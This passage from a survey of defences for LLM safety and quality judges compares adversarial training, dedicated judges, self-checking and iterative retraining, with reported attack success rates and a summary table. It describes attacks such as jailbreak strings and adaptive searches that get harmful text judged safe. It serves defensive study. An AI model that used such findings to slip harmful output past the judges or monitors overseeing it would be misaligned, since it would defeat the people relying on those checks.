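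Most of this improvement came from the ordinary training data. The smaller judge is a version of Qwen2.5 7B, which accepted 12.6% of the empty answers before any special training. Another group had trained the same model on the original 160,000 examples, and that version accepted only 1.1%. The extra 20,000 examples reduced this to 0.1% and had a clearer effect on the worst single result, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

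The extra examples hardly affected accuracy on normal answers. Accuracy went from 95.0% with the original training data to 94.5% with the extra examples on one test set, and from 82.5% to 84.4% on a harder one. The developer has to find or generate the examples and train the judge on them, which rules out this defence for commercial judges whose vendors don't allow training.

The test was not adaptive, because nobody had chosen the ten phrases to defeat the trained version of the judge. The phrases were new to the judge, but some closely resemble the training examples.

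Zhao and colleagues also tried having the judge reason step by step and taking a majority of five votes. This reduced the acceptance rate of Qwen2.5 72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised that of Qwen2.5 7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. The errors were apparently not random, and repeating a judgement helps only with random errors.

The other remedy was to hide the question and give the judge only the two answers to compare. On school maths problems, the larger model's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to 0%, but on general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The equivalent for a safety judge would be to hide the user's request, which would also remove context the judge may need.

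Training safety judges on misleading examples has protected them less against adaptive attacks than against others. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026), this training cut the success rate of one family of attacks from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%, but a search guided by the trained judge's scores still got 47 of 50 harmful texts classified as safe.

### Choosing a dedicated judge

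Eiras and colleagues recommended judges built only for safety, partly because a simple claim of safety had misled the general-purpose judge Selene Mini. Other studies have not found that safety-only judges consistently perform better.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested seven attacks on ten models. The average success rate was 75.6% against general-purpose models and 75.5% against models trained as judges. The attacks also raised the trained judges' scores about twice as much as the general-purpose models' scores. These judges rate quality rather than safety, so the result is evidence only about whether specialised training helps in general.

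Among the individual models, JudgeLM 13B had the lowest average attack success rate, at 62.3%, compared with 76.7% for its smaller version. Models with stronger reasoning did no better. Attacks succeeded 92.1% of the time against gpt-oss-120b and 82.8% against GPT-5, though they usually changed GPT-5's scores only slightly.

The results for safety judges are just as uneven. Llama Guard 3 was easily misled about phishing emails, while added refusals hardly affected Qwen3Guard. An operator therefore has to look at results for the particular judge in use.

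A dedicated judge is often small and takes little compute to run, but it may fail outside the task it was trained for, as Llama Guard 3 did with instructions planted in tool results. Dedicated judges have also been tested adaptively. In one such test, Gao's search against HarmBench's classifier reversed most of the detections it targeted.

### A model that checks its own output

Before dedicated judges became common, researchers tried asking a chatbot to check its own work. Brown, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024), using models that are now several years old. They used a second call to the same model or a different one to classify the user's request, the answer or both. The system refused if the checker found harm.

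In one test, the chatbot Vicuna 7B received 100 harmful requests, each followed by a jailbreak string found by an automated search. Without a model checking for harmful text, the attack succeeded 95% of the time. With Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 or GPT-4 as the checker, the success rate was close to 0%.

A checker can flag a harmful request containing an adversarial string without recognising the harm. When researchers attached such a string to 100 harmless requests, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 flagged all of them, and GPT-4 flagged 68%. The strange characters alone were evidently enough to trigger a refusal. The same four checkers flagged at most 2% of ordinary harmless requests, so the defence would rarely affect normal users. Its main drawback is the additional model call.

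Llama Guard 2, a dedicated judge that Meta built from Llama 3, did much worse. When it read both the request and the answer, 83% of the attacks still succeeded. Brown and colleagues suggest that its special training may have made it more likely to misclassify unnatural text.

Unlike most of the defences here, this one was tested adaptively, with a single attack aimed at both the chatbot and its checker. The jailbreak alone then worked on 67% of requests to Vicuna instead of 95%. But when Vicuna checked only its own answers, it caught none of the harmful ones, so the final success rate was also 67% and the check contributed nothing to the improvement.

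The checker did better when it read both the request and the answer. In that version, Vicuna complied with 80% of the requests, and the check reduced the success rate to 21%. GPT-4 was the most resistant model in a related test, where an attack developed on other models succeeded against it at most 10% of the time. The researchers describe their adaptive attacks as baselines and say that stronger ones are possible.

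### Regular retraining

Training on a fixed set of misleading examples protects a judge mainly against attacks like those in the set. Several groups therefore train the judge repeatedly, each time on new failures found by automated attackers.

*DARWIN* (2026) describes a system in which the attacker keeps adding strategies and learns from the current judge's verdicts. A judge trained repeatedly against this attacker caught 95.0% of harmful texts on average over nine test sets. A judge that received the same amount of training on a fixed collection of attacks caught 89.6%, missing about twice as many. When the attacker received no feedback from the judge, the resulting judge caught 91.7%.

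A harder test used families of attacks left out of training. Their success rate fell from 54% to 26% as the attacker's collection grew from 50 strategies to 200, but ended at 49% when the collection stayed at 50. Retraining therefore helped against unfamiliar attacks but did not stop them all. The share of harmful texts caught does not measure changes in false alarms.

Updating a guardrail (a filter like those described here) against an attacker may bring smaller gains with each round. *FORK* (2026) alternates four updates to an attacker with four updates to a guardrail. Averaged over all versions of the attacker, the attack success rate fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the guardrail's first update and to 32.7% after its second. The share of legitimate tasks completed during attacks rose from 58.1% to 64.1%, so the guardrail wasn't merely blocking more.

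After each of the first three guardrail updates, the attacker's next version did better against the updated guardrail by 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points. With 65 test cases, that is about one to three more successes, too few to show that the attacker was catching up. All these cases were used in training, so success rates on new cases could be higher.

Retraining can't fix failures that go undetected. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) identifies this weakness in two earlier systems. One uses a separate classifier to look for the judge's mistakes, so an attack that misleads both never enters the training data. The other retrains only when incoming text looks unusual, so it may overlook harmful text that resembles normal traffic. The first problem is serious for safety judges because they share many of their errors.

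Retraining can make a judge worse in other ways. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the abstract of a conference talk, describes a precaution against this. Automated agents attack the live judge, and the developers train a new version on confirmed misses and on legitimate requests that the judge wrongly blocked. They release it only if it still catches as much harm as before and its false alarms stay within a set limit. The abstract gives no results. A practical drawback, according to the abstract, is that people have to sort through a large volume of machine-generated reports.

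These methods are more adaptive than a fixed test because the attacker responds to the judge during training. A fair final test would still need a new attacker that knows about the retraining but took no part in it.

### The defences compared

The table also includes panels of judges and human review of low-confidence verdicts, two defences from earlier experiments. The success rates come from different tasks, so they can't be ranked against each other.

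| Defence | Evidence | Cost | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-tokenisation | Attack success on quality marks fell from 59.7% to 16.8% | Kept only 29.7% of normal behaviour | No |
| Perplexity filters | Attack success fell to 21.7–27.7% | Blocked more than half of ordinary texts; extra scoring passes | No |
| Model-based detector | Attack success fell to 27.3% | Blocked a third of ordinary texts; one extra call | No |
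| Markers, reminders and warnings | No reduction in attack success | Small changes to normal marks | No |
| StruQ adaptation | Reduction of 6.5 points, possibly chance | Lost 16% of normal behaviour | No |
| Different prompt template | One judge's failure rate ranged from 1.1% to 42.8% | Longer judgements with the new template; needs testing for each judge | No |
| Telling the judge that disclaimers don't make an answer safe | Indirect and mixed | A few extra tokens | No |
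| Training on misleading examples | Nearly empty answers accepted 0.1% of the time, down from 1.1%; large gain for one safety judge | Collecting examples and training; little loss of accuracy | Yes, for the safety judge; mostly beaten |
| Dedicated judge | No consistent advantage | May fail outside its own task | Yes, for HarmBench's classifier; 21 of 30 detections reversed |
| Self-checking | Jailbreak success fell from 95% to almost 0 | One extra call | Yes; success rate up to 67% |
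| Regular retraining | Misses fell from 10.4% to 5.0% in *DARWIN* | Repeated attacks, training and review | Partly; the attacker adapted during training |
| Panel of judges | The best trio was more robust than a typical single judge but still favoured apologies | One call per judge | No |
| Human review of low-confidence verdicts | Would have caught all 7 requests that one attack got past Jev; in another test, 13.8% of attacked questions got a wrong answer without review | Reviewers' time | Partly; a search attacked Jev but was not designed around the review rule |
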